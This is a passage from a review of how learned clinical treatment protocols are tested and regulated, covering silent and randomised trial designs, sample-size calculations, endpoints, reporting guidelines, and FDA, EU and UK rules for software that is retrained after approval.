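| Estimation | Does the protocol score better than current care and simple rules? | A protocol that does no better than random doses |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A gain that disappears with another reward, hospital or patient group |
| Prospective study | Does the protocol help in practice? | A protocol that fails on live data, that doctors ignore or that harms patients |
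| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | A protocol that no longer suits current patients or treatments |

A protocol that fails at any stage should not advance without changes, and passing an early stage does not remove the need for later ones. OVISS, for example, performed well at estimation, but its results were no longer statistically significant in several stress tests. That would be a reason to rework the reward before starting a trial.

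A protocol is harder to stress test than a model that only predicts, because it changes patients' treatment and may bring them into conditions that were rare in the records. A prediction model can be tested on another hospital's patients without changing their treatment.

The fifth stage covers evidence of very different strength, from software that runs unseen to a full randomised trial. The review therefore proposes an "evidence card" for each study, showing whether the protocol had reached silent use, assisted use or randomised evaluation. Researchers would also record the versions they rejected and what would make the chosen version unacceptable. If 20 teams each publish only their best protocol, readers can't tell how many attempts failed.

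### Silent trials

In a silent trial, such as XP1, the protocol runs on live patient data, but the staff treating those patients don't see its advice. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old records. For instance, the archive may list a laboratory result under the time when a nurse took the blood, even though the result reached the computer 40 minutes later. In live use, a protocol that worked well on the archive would then lack that result when it had to make a recommendation.

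Silent trials are also cheap and put patients at little risk. If a fault affects one patient in 100, a silent trial of 300 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case. But the protocol doesn't affect care during the trial, so the trial can't measure its benefit. Every protocol that will influence the use of drugs or devices should go through a silent trial first.

### Randomising once or at every decision

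An ordinary randomised trial assigns each patient once, either to care guided by the protocol or to usual care. This design suits a finished protocol, however many decisions it involves. The diabetes protocol in Singapore could produce trillions of treatment sequences, but a trial can evaluate it without testing each one. The result shows whether the protocol as a whole is better than usual care, though not which of its recommendations helped.

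A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) is more useful for building a protocol. Suppose a clinic randomises 800 patients to drug A or drug B. After three months, half of the patients on each drug have reached their target and stay on that drug. The clinic randomises the rest again, either to add insulin or to switch drugs. The trial now contains four protocols, including "start with B and add insulin if B fails".

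Of the 400 patients who started on B, 300 had care that fits this protocol: 200 who reached their target and 100 who did not and added insulin. Suppose 70% of the 200 and 50% of the 100 do well in the long run. The plain average is 63%, which is too high because it gives too little weight to patients in whom B failed. They are half of the patients who started on B but only a third of the 300, because the clinic gave the other 100 a different drug. Counting each patient who added insulin twice corrects for this and gives 60%.

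In a SMART, the number of possible protocols grows quickly with the number of decisions. With ten decisions and two options at each, only about one patient in 1,000 would follow any given sequence. The design therefore suits problems with two or three important decisions and a few options at each. Micro-randomised trials are better suited to frequent, low-risk prompts.

### Randomising doctors or hospitals

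Cluster trials randomise doctors, wards or hospitals rather than individual patients, so that doctors don't apply the protocol's advice to patients in the comparison group. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* randomised emergency doctors. One group received AI feedback on all of their sepsis patients at discharge, while the comparison group had a minority of its cases reviewed externally three months later. Randomising individual patients would have made little sense, because doctors would have applied what they learned from the feedback to all their patients.

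The price is a larger trial, since patients of the same doctor or hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ at 0.02, clusters of six patients raise the number by 10%, but clusters of 100 nearly triple it. VASSPR reduces this cost by having each hospital use both thresholds at different times, which allows a comparison within the hospital. That works for a dose threshold. It would work less well for a learned protocol if doctors kept following its advice after the hospital had switched it off.

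Some hospitals compare results before and after they introduce a system. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports such a study at Lausanne University Hospital, with 97,559 stays in wards that used the system and 25,851 in control wards. Among patients whom an algorithm flagged as having sepsis, mortality fell in the wards with the system but not in the control wards.

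The control wards make this stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But staff in the wards with the system also began to record sepsis more often. If staff look harder for sepsis, they may find milder cases, and mortality among recorded cases can then fall even if no additional patients survive. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. Adding 25 milder cases, with one death among them, lowers mortality from 20% to 17%. Randomising the wards would not remove this problem unless the researchers counted deaths among all patients, not only those with recorded sepsis.

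### How many patients does a trial need?

Suppose 30% of patients with septic shock die under usual care, and a hospital group hopes that a protocol will lower this to 28%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With death rates of 0.30 and 0.28, the formula gives about 8,100 patients per group, or 16,200 in total.

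| Fall in mortality | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| From 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| From 30% to 28% | 8,100 |
| From 30% to 29% | 33,000 |

Halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. If doctors reject half of the recommendations that would have helped, the expected fall shrinks from two points to one, and the hospital group needs 33,000 patients per arm. If it randomises whole intensive care units with 100 patients each and ρ is 0.02, detecting even the two-point fall takes about 24,000 patients per arm.

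Retrospective estimates are a poor basis for sample-size calculations. If OVISS's odds ratio of 0.81 were the true effect, the protocol would lower a death rate of 30% to about 26%, and a trial would need about 1,800 patients per group to detect the difference. If the true effect were closer to the relative risk of 0.95 from earlier trials of vasopressin and related drugs, the trial would need about 14,400 per group. A team that relied on the retrospective estimate would then recruit an eighth of the patients it needed and would probably miss a real benefit.

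Trials of this size are possible. UK-ROX, reported by Daniel Martin and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2025, randomised 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 British intensive care units to a lower oxygen target or usual care. Recruitment took about three and a half years. The work was manageable because the trial made a simple comparison and used data the units already collected.

A trial can also be much smaller if it enrols only patients for whom the protocol and the doctors disagree. Confirming the Michigan diuretic protocol's estimated effect of half a percentage point across all patients would take about 35,000 patients per group, most of whom would receive the same treatment either way. In stays that included either of the two states where the protocol departs from common practice, the estimated fall was 1.6 points, though the true effect may well be smaller. A trial of those patients would need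 about 1,800 per group to confirm a fall of that size, and the hospital saw 2,152 such stays in the test year.

### Better decisions and better outcomes

The endpoint is the result that a trial uses to judge success. Two 2026 trials of other kinds of system show how much the choice of endpoint matters. In one, set in Kenyan primary care, clinicians with computer support made better decisions, but treatment failed at nearly the same rate in both groups (2.2% and 2.0%). If the trial had measured only the quality of decisions, it would have looked like a clear success.

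The better decisions may still have been worthwhile. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so the rate of treatment failure has little room to fall. Detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients per group. A trial with a rare endpoint can therefore miss a small benefit, but rating the decisions instead can show a benefit that patients never experience. Researchers who can't run the larger trial can focus on higher-risk patients, whose outcomes are more likely to change with a better decision.

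In the other trial, which tested automated oxygen, patients spent 85% of the time within their target range with the device, compared with 63% without it. This is good evidence that the device helps keep patients in range. Whether they benefit depends on whether the target range itself matters, and UK-ROX gives reason for caution, because about 35% of patients in each group died within 90 days although the groups received quite different amounts of oxygen. Automated control might still save nurses' time or prevent dangerous extremes, but a trial would have to measure those benefits.

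Wang and colleagues' insulin trial measured glucose. Glucose and hypoglycaemia are reasonable endpoints for a hospital trial because patients stay only a few days. A trial of long-term diabetes care would also have to count deaths and complications. ACCORD did, and found more deaths in the group with better glucose control.

### Testing the advice and the doctor together

When a doctor can accept or reject a recommendation, a trial measures what the doctor and the software achieve together. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023) studied this by asking 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for sepsis patients described on a screen. For each case, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors chose, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple explanation.

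The AI's advice shifted the doctors' doses significantly, but adding an explanation didn't increase its influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations also didn't predict whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. A hospital therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out how a system affects treatment. The 14 doctors who rated Wang and colleagues' system liked it, giving it 4.14 out of 5, but that doesn't show it improved their decisions.

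An experiment on a screen can't show how doctors behave on a busy ward. In a more realistic test, 38 intensive care doctors treated simulated patients alongside an AI adviser that sometimes made unsafe suggestions. Most of the doctors rejected the unsafe suggestions. This is reassuring, but the exercise was short, and a doctor who has seen 500 sensible recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

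Doctors' trust can also change during a trial. Before the trial, Wang and colleagues showed doctors the system's insulin plans twice, at least two weeks apart, and the doctors adopted more of them the second time. A short trial may therefore underestimate the benefit of good advice or the harm of bad advice.

A two-group trial also can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of a reminder. A screen that draws attention to a patient's falling blood pressure may help even if the recommended dose is no better than the doctor's own. Adding a third group, whose doctors see a simple guideline rule on the same screen, would show whether the learned protocol adds anything beyond the reminder. This comparison matters most for protocols that are expensive to maintain or hard to explain.

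### Reporting standards

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report about such studies. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers the results of randomised trials. Both appeared in 2020 as extensions of general trial guidelines. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small early studies in which doctors first use a system with real patients. The AI Clinician's bedside study and the insulin trial are of this kind.

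Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained and handled the input data, how people interacted with the system, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also report an analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI covers the users in more detail, including their training, how often they followed the advice, and how the system fitted into their work.

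Fan and colleagues' article shows why such details matter. They write that the app learns only from historical data, "without real-time exploration in patients", but also that it occasionally chooses an option other than the one with the highest estimated value, which is exploration. They state that leaks played no part in the reward, but in their clinical example penalties fall when leaks become less frequent. Readers can't tell from the article exactly what the 16 men received, so another team couldn't repeat the trial with confidence.

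A study with one group and 16 patients could follow every item in DECIDE-AI and still be unable to show benefit, because good reporting doesn't make a weak design stronger. The guidelines also fit fixed systems best. CONSORT-AI has no specific items for systems that keep learning during use. These systems were discussed during its development, but no items were added because they were still at an early stage. For a protocol that changes, a trial report should at least give the date of every update, the rule that triggered it and the number of patients treated under each version.

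### When the protocol changes faster than the trial

A large trial may take three or four years, while a clinic could retrain its protocol every year or even every night. By the time the results arrive, nobody may be using the version the trial tested. Developers can reasonably object that a full trial of each version would prevent them from correcting known faults. Usual care isn't always well tested either, and delaying a better protocol harms patients. If a protocol lowers mortality from 30% to 28%, about 160 more of the 8,100 patients in the comparison group will die than if they had received it.

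If the protocol instead raises mortality by two percentage points, the trial would cause about 160 deaths. Adopting the protocol without a trial would cause that many for every 8,100 patients treated, until someone noticed. Hospitals might not notice, because changes in patients and staff can easily hide a two-point rise. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs tested in CAST when the trial revealed the harm.

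Some of the delay is avoidable. A trial can test the procedure for updating the protocol, rather than a single version, by randomising patients to usual care or to whichever version is current. As with a permanent comparison group, the result is an average over versions, so it can support continuing the procedure but can't establish the effect of the latest version alone. Hospitals can also randomise patients as part of routine care, as in UK-ROX, making it easier to continue the comparison after the first result.

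*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that the required evidence should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is. That is a better principle than a single standard for all protocols. It could lead to requirements like these:

| Decision | If the advice is wrong | Before routine use | For a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to walk | The user ignores it or deletes the app | Micro-randomised or small randomised trial | Automatic updates within fixed limits |
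| Change of diabetes drug | The doctor can often correct it at the next visit, but severe hypoglycaemia can do lasting harm | Silent trial, then a randomised trial with long follow-up | Silent trial and a continuing randomised comparison |
| Vasopressor dose or ventilator setting | The patient may die before anyone can correct it | Silent trial, then a large randomised trial that counts deaths | New trial unless the advice changes for very few patients |
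| Place in a care programme | One person can join later, but repeated refusals can harm a whole group | Cluster trial with results for each group | Check of who gains and loses places |

For some important decisions, informed doctors would accept either option, which makes a randomised trial ethical. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recent trials have not settled whether patients with sepsis do better with more or less fluid early on. A hospital could therefore test a protocol that chooses an amount within that range. If a protocol recommends something few doctors would accept, such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients, the hospital should reject it without a trial.

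For high-risk treatments, the hardest judgment is whether an update is small enough to rely on an earlier trial. Even when an update only retrains the system on one more year of data, its size should be judged by how many patients would receive different advice. If a new version changed the advice for 2% of patients, and every change raised the patient's risk of death by five percentage points, overall mortality would rise by 0.1 points. If it changed the advice for 40% of patients, the same error would raise mortality by two points, as much as the trial was designed to detect.

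A hospital can count these differences before anyone uses the new version by running both versions silently on the same patients. Even a routine update could produce many differences, since a different random starting point was enough to change most recommendations in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis analysis. An update that changed that much would be a new protocol and need its own trial.

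## What do regulators require of a protocol that changes?

Developers normally have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if they change an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A protocol retrained every year could need a new application each time. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the developer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

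### What a change control plan contains

The FDA published detailed recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024. It replaced that document in August 2025 with a new edition that keeps the same three parts.

In the description of modifications, the developer lists each planned change and how often it will happen. The developer also states whether software or people will put the change into effect, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA advises including only a few specific changes, all within the device's intended use.

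The developer explains in the modification protocol how the team will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The team should set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people who train the model. A version that fails stays out of use unless the team can resolve the failure.

Each new version of a protocol should be compared with the original as well as with the version before it. Suppose patients' glucose is in range 85% of the time under the original protocol, and a new version passes if its figure is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. After five updates, time in range could fall to 75% without any version failing. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original would keep it at 83% or above, sampling error aside.

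In the impact assessment, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A developer who makes significant changes outside the plan without new authorisation risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, set out similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document isn't binding, and it warns that some countries may not accept such plans, or may not allow versions that differ between hospitals or patients.

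### A yearly update to an insulin protocol

Suppose the FDA has authorised a protocol that advises doctors on insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, with a plan to retrain it once a year. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new application. The FDA's 2024 examples suggest which changes to this protocol would require one.

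| Update | New authorisation? | Closest FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on another year of patients, with the same inputs, reward and dose limits | No, if the new version passes the planned tests | Patient monitor retrained to give fewer false alarms |
| Accept readings from a new glucose meter | No, if the plan set the meter's minimum accuracy | Skin-lesion software used on new smartphones |
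| Improve doses for adults with kidney disease | No, if the plan named this group | Ventilator software retrained for patients with one condition |
| Judge the new version by a different standard from the one in the plan | Yes | Ventilator software tested against a different reference standard |
| Advise on children | Yes | Imaging system used in a new population |
| Send doses to patients instead of doctors | Yes | Skin-lesion software offered directly to patients |

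The ventilator software is the closest of these to a treatment protocol. Its developer checks the retrained version against patients' outcomes and adverse events, but the FDA doesn't say whether that check must be randomised.

A change to the reward is harder to classify. The FDA lists loss functions and optimisation criteria among the parts of a model that a developer may plan to modify, so a developer could probably include a heavier penalty for hypoglycaemia in the plan. If the developer thought of the penalty only after seeing the first year's results, they would probably have to apply again.

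Yearly updates also limit what the tests can measure. Suppose 2% of patients have severe hypoglycaemia each year, and a new version passes only if a randomised comparison rules out a rise of more than one percentage point. Even if the two versions were equally safe, the developer would need about 3,100 patients on each to have an 80% chance of passing. Kidney failure would take far longer to measure. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to base the test on glucose or agreement with doctors.

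The FDA also reviews the plan before the data for later versions exist, so the impact assessment can't show how many patients will get different advice. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting what may change. A developer could promise to apply again if an update changed the dose for more than 5% of patients, but the FDA doesn't recommend a figure like this.

### When advice to a doctor counts as a device

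A developer needs a change control plan only if the software is legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
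- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording.

A protocol that analyses readings from a continuous glucose sensor fails the first condition. A short rule based on HbA1c results in the patient's record might meet all four. A neural network with 49 inputs, like the Singapore protocol, would have difficulty meeting the last, because a doctor can see the inputs but not why they led to a particular dose. Software that gives advice directly to patients or caregivers is generally a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

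The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. It now intends to ease enforcement for some software that gives doctors a single recommendation, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. The agency made the change without seeking public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Easing enforcement is a policy choice, so the FDA could reverse it without a new law.

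Software that meets all four conditions needs neither authorisation nor a plan, however often its developer changes it. The doctor's review is then the main protection, and it works poorly against confounding. If software advised against treatment because treated patients in the hospital example died more often, an experienced doctor might distrust the comparison but couldn't correct it from the two death rates alone.

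### Why a wellbeing app needs less evidence

A wellbeing app can avoid FDA review if it is intended only for general wellness and poses a low risk. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also revised on 6 January, lets developers claim that an app helps users manage stress or sleep. They may also mention some illnesses, for example by saying that tracking sleep and exercise may help people live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

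Two apps could therefore use the same algorithm, with the same mood ratings as the reward, but face very different rules. The developer of the wellness app could launch it without a trial and retrain it every night without a change control plan, and the FDA wouldn't expect the developer to report harm. The agency warns that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

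The new version also clarifies and somewhat expands the policy by adding criteria for non-invasive sensors that estimate bodily measurements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure may now qualify if its developer has validated the values and makes no medical claims. A product whose readings guide medication doses, such as an insulin-dosing tool, cannot qualify.

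This division makes sense for step counters and relaxing music, but less so for a chatbot that learns from distressed users. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology that could be unsafe without specific controls. The last criterion could cover a chatbot that encourages a few vulnerable users to take drugs, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. But the FDA's examples of higher risk are physical, such as lasers, implants and electrical stimulation, and none concerns harmful advice.

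### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for treatment, but not software for lifestyle or wellbeing. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin protocol would probably be in class IIb or III. Its manufacturer would have to show a benefit that matters to patients, keep collecting clinical data after launch, and get approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

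The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties.

| Systems | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and public decisions on eligibility for healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

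So neither set of duties will apply in December 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

Article 15 is one of the Act's two provisions on systems that continue to learn after launch. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The clinic that stopped prescribing drug D had a problem of this kind. The Act doesn't specify a remedy. One possible remedy is to randomise some patients to D, but that could bring the clinic under the rules for clinical research.

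It is also unclear whether Article 15's provision covers a protocol that stays fixed all year until its developer releases a retrained version. A narrow reading would exclude it because the software doesn't learn while in use.

Article 43 of the AI Act resembles the American plan. If the developer specifies a change at the first assessment and includes it in the technical documentation, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment under the Act. The Medical Device Regulation still applies, so the notified body may have to approve the update.

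Part of the AI Act already applies to wellbeing apps. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers AI that has this effect even if nobody intended it, so it could apply to a chatbot that learned manipulation from user ratings. But it doesn't require the developer to test for manipulation before launch.

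### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change control plans in principle. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five principles for these plans: they should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and managed over the product's whole life. The IMDRF document uses the same five principles.

British law has moved more slowly. The main device regulations date from 2002, and by the end of 2025 they had no equivalent of the American provision for approving changes in advance, so developers of adaptive devices had to assess significant changes under the ordinary rules. The MHRA has been studying how to regulate AI devices through a pilot programme, the AI Airlock, and a national commission set up in September 2025 was due to recommend a new framework in 2026. Since June 2025, manufacturers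 in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor devices already in use.

### Has a regulator authorised a protocol that keeps learning?

No regulator is confirmed to have authorised a treatment protocol that retrains itself on patients' outcomes. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates, but it names no authorised device that uses them, and all its example devices are hypothetical. Such a device could still exist, because public summaries may leave out trade secrets. HeartSteps and Oralytics learned during use, but they were research studies.

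The FDA has authorised devices that adapt to individual patients. In 2023 it cleared the iLet, an insulin pump system that starts from a patient's weight and adjusts its doses as glucose readings arrive, but the rule for making those adjustments is fixed. In reinforcement learning terms, the patient's history is part of the state and the protocol doesn't change.

In the iLet's main trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, researchers randomised 326 people with type 1 diabetes. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. This is much stronger evidence than there is for any learned protocol in Frost and colleagues' review, but the trial was short and HbA1c is a surrogate for long-term outcomes.

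### What the rules leave to the developer

| Rules | Confounding | Surrogates | Long-term outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Developers explain how they will limit bias in the data | Developers give clinical reasons for the pass mark | Developers monitor safety and performance |
| EU device law | Manufacturers critically evaluate the clinical data | Benefits must matter to patients | Manufacturers collect clinical data after launch |
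| EU AI Act | Developers check data for bias and address feedback loops | Developers report suitable measures of accuracy | Developers monitor the system throughout its life |
| FDA wellness policy | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

The FDA asks about bias, including unequal access to treatment, but not about why doctors treated one patient and not another. Separate test data can't make up for that omission. If the hospital in the earlier example trained its protocol on half of its records and tested it on the other half, treatment would look equally harmful in both. A regulator may still ask for a randomised trial when it reviews a particular device, but the rules for updates don't require one.

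Developers also have considerable freedom in choosing surrogate outcomes. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which had advised developers to show that their software's output had a valid link to the patient's condition (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). The law still requires valid scientific evidence, but developers now have less official advice on how to provide it. EU law sets a clearer goal by requiring benefits that matter to patients, although a manufacturer can still argue that lower HbA1c is such a benefit.

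None of these rules sets a minimum follow-up period for each new version. A developer could therefore update an insulin protocol every year without learning whether it prevents kidney failure. The rules also do not require a permanent comparison group.
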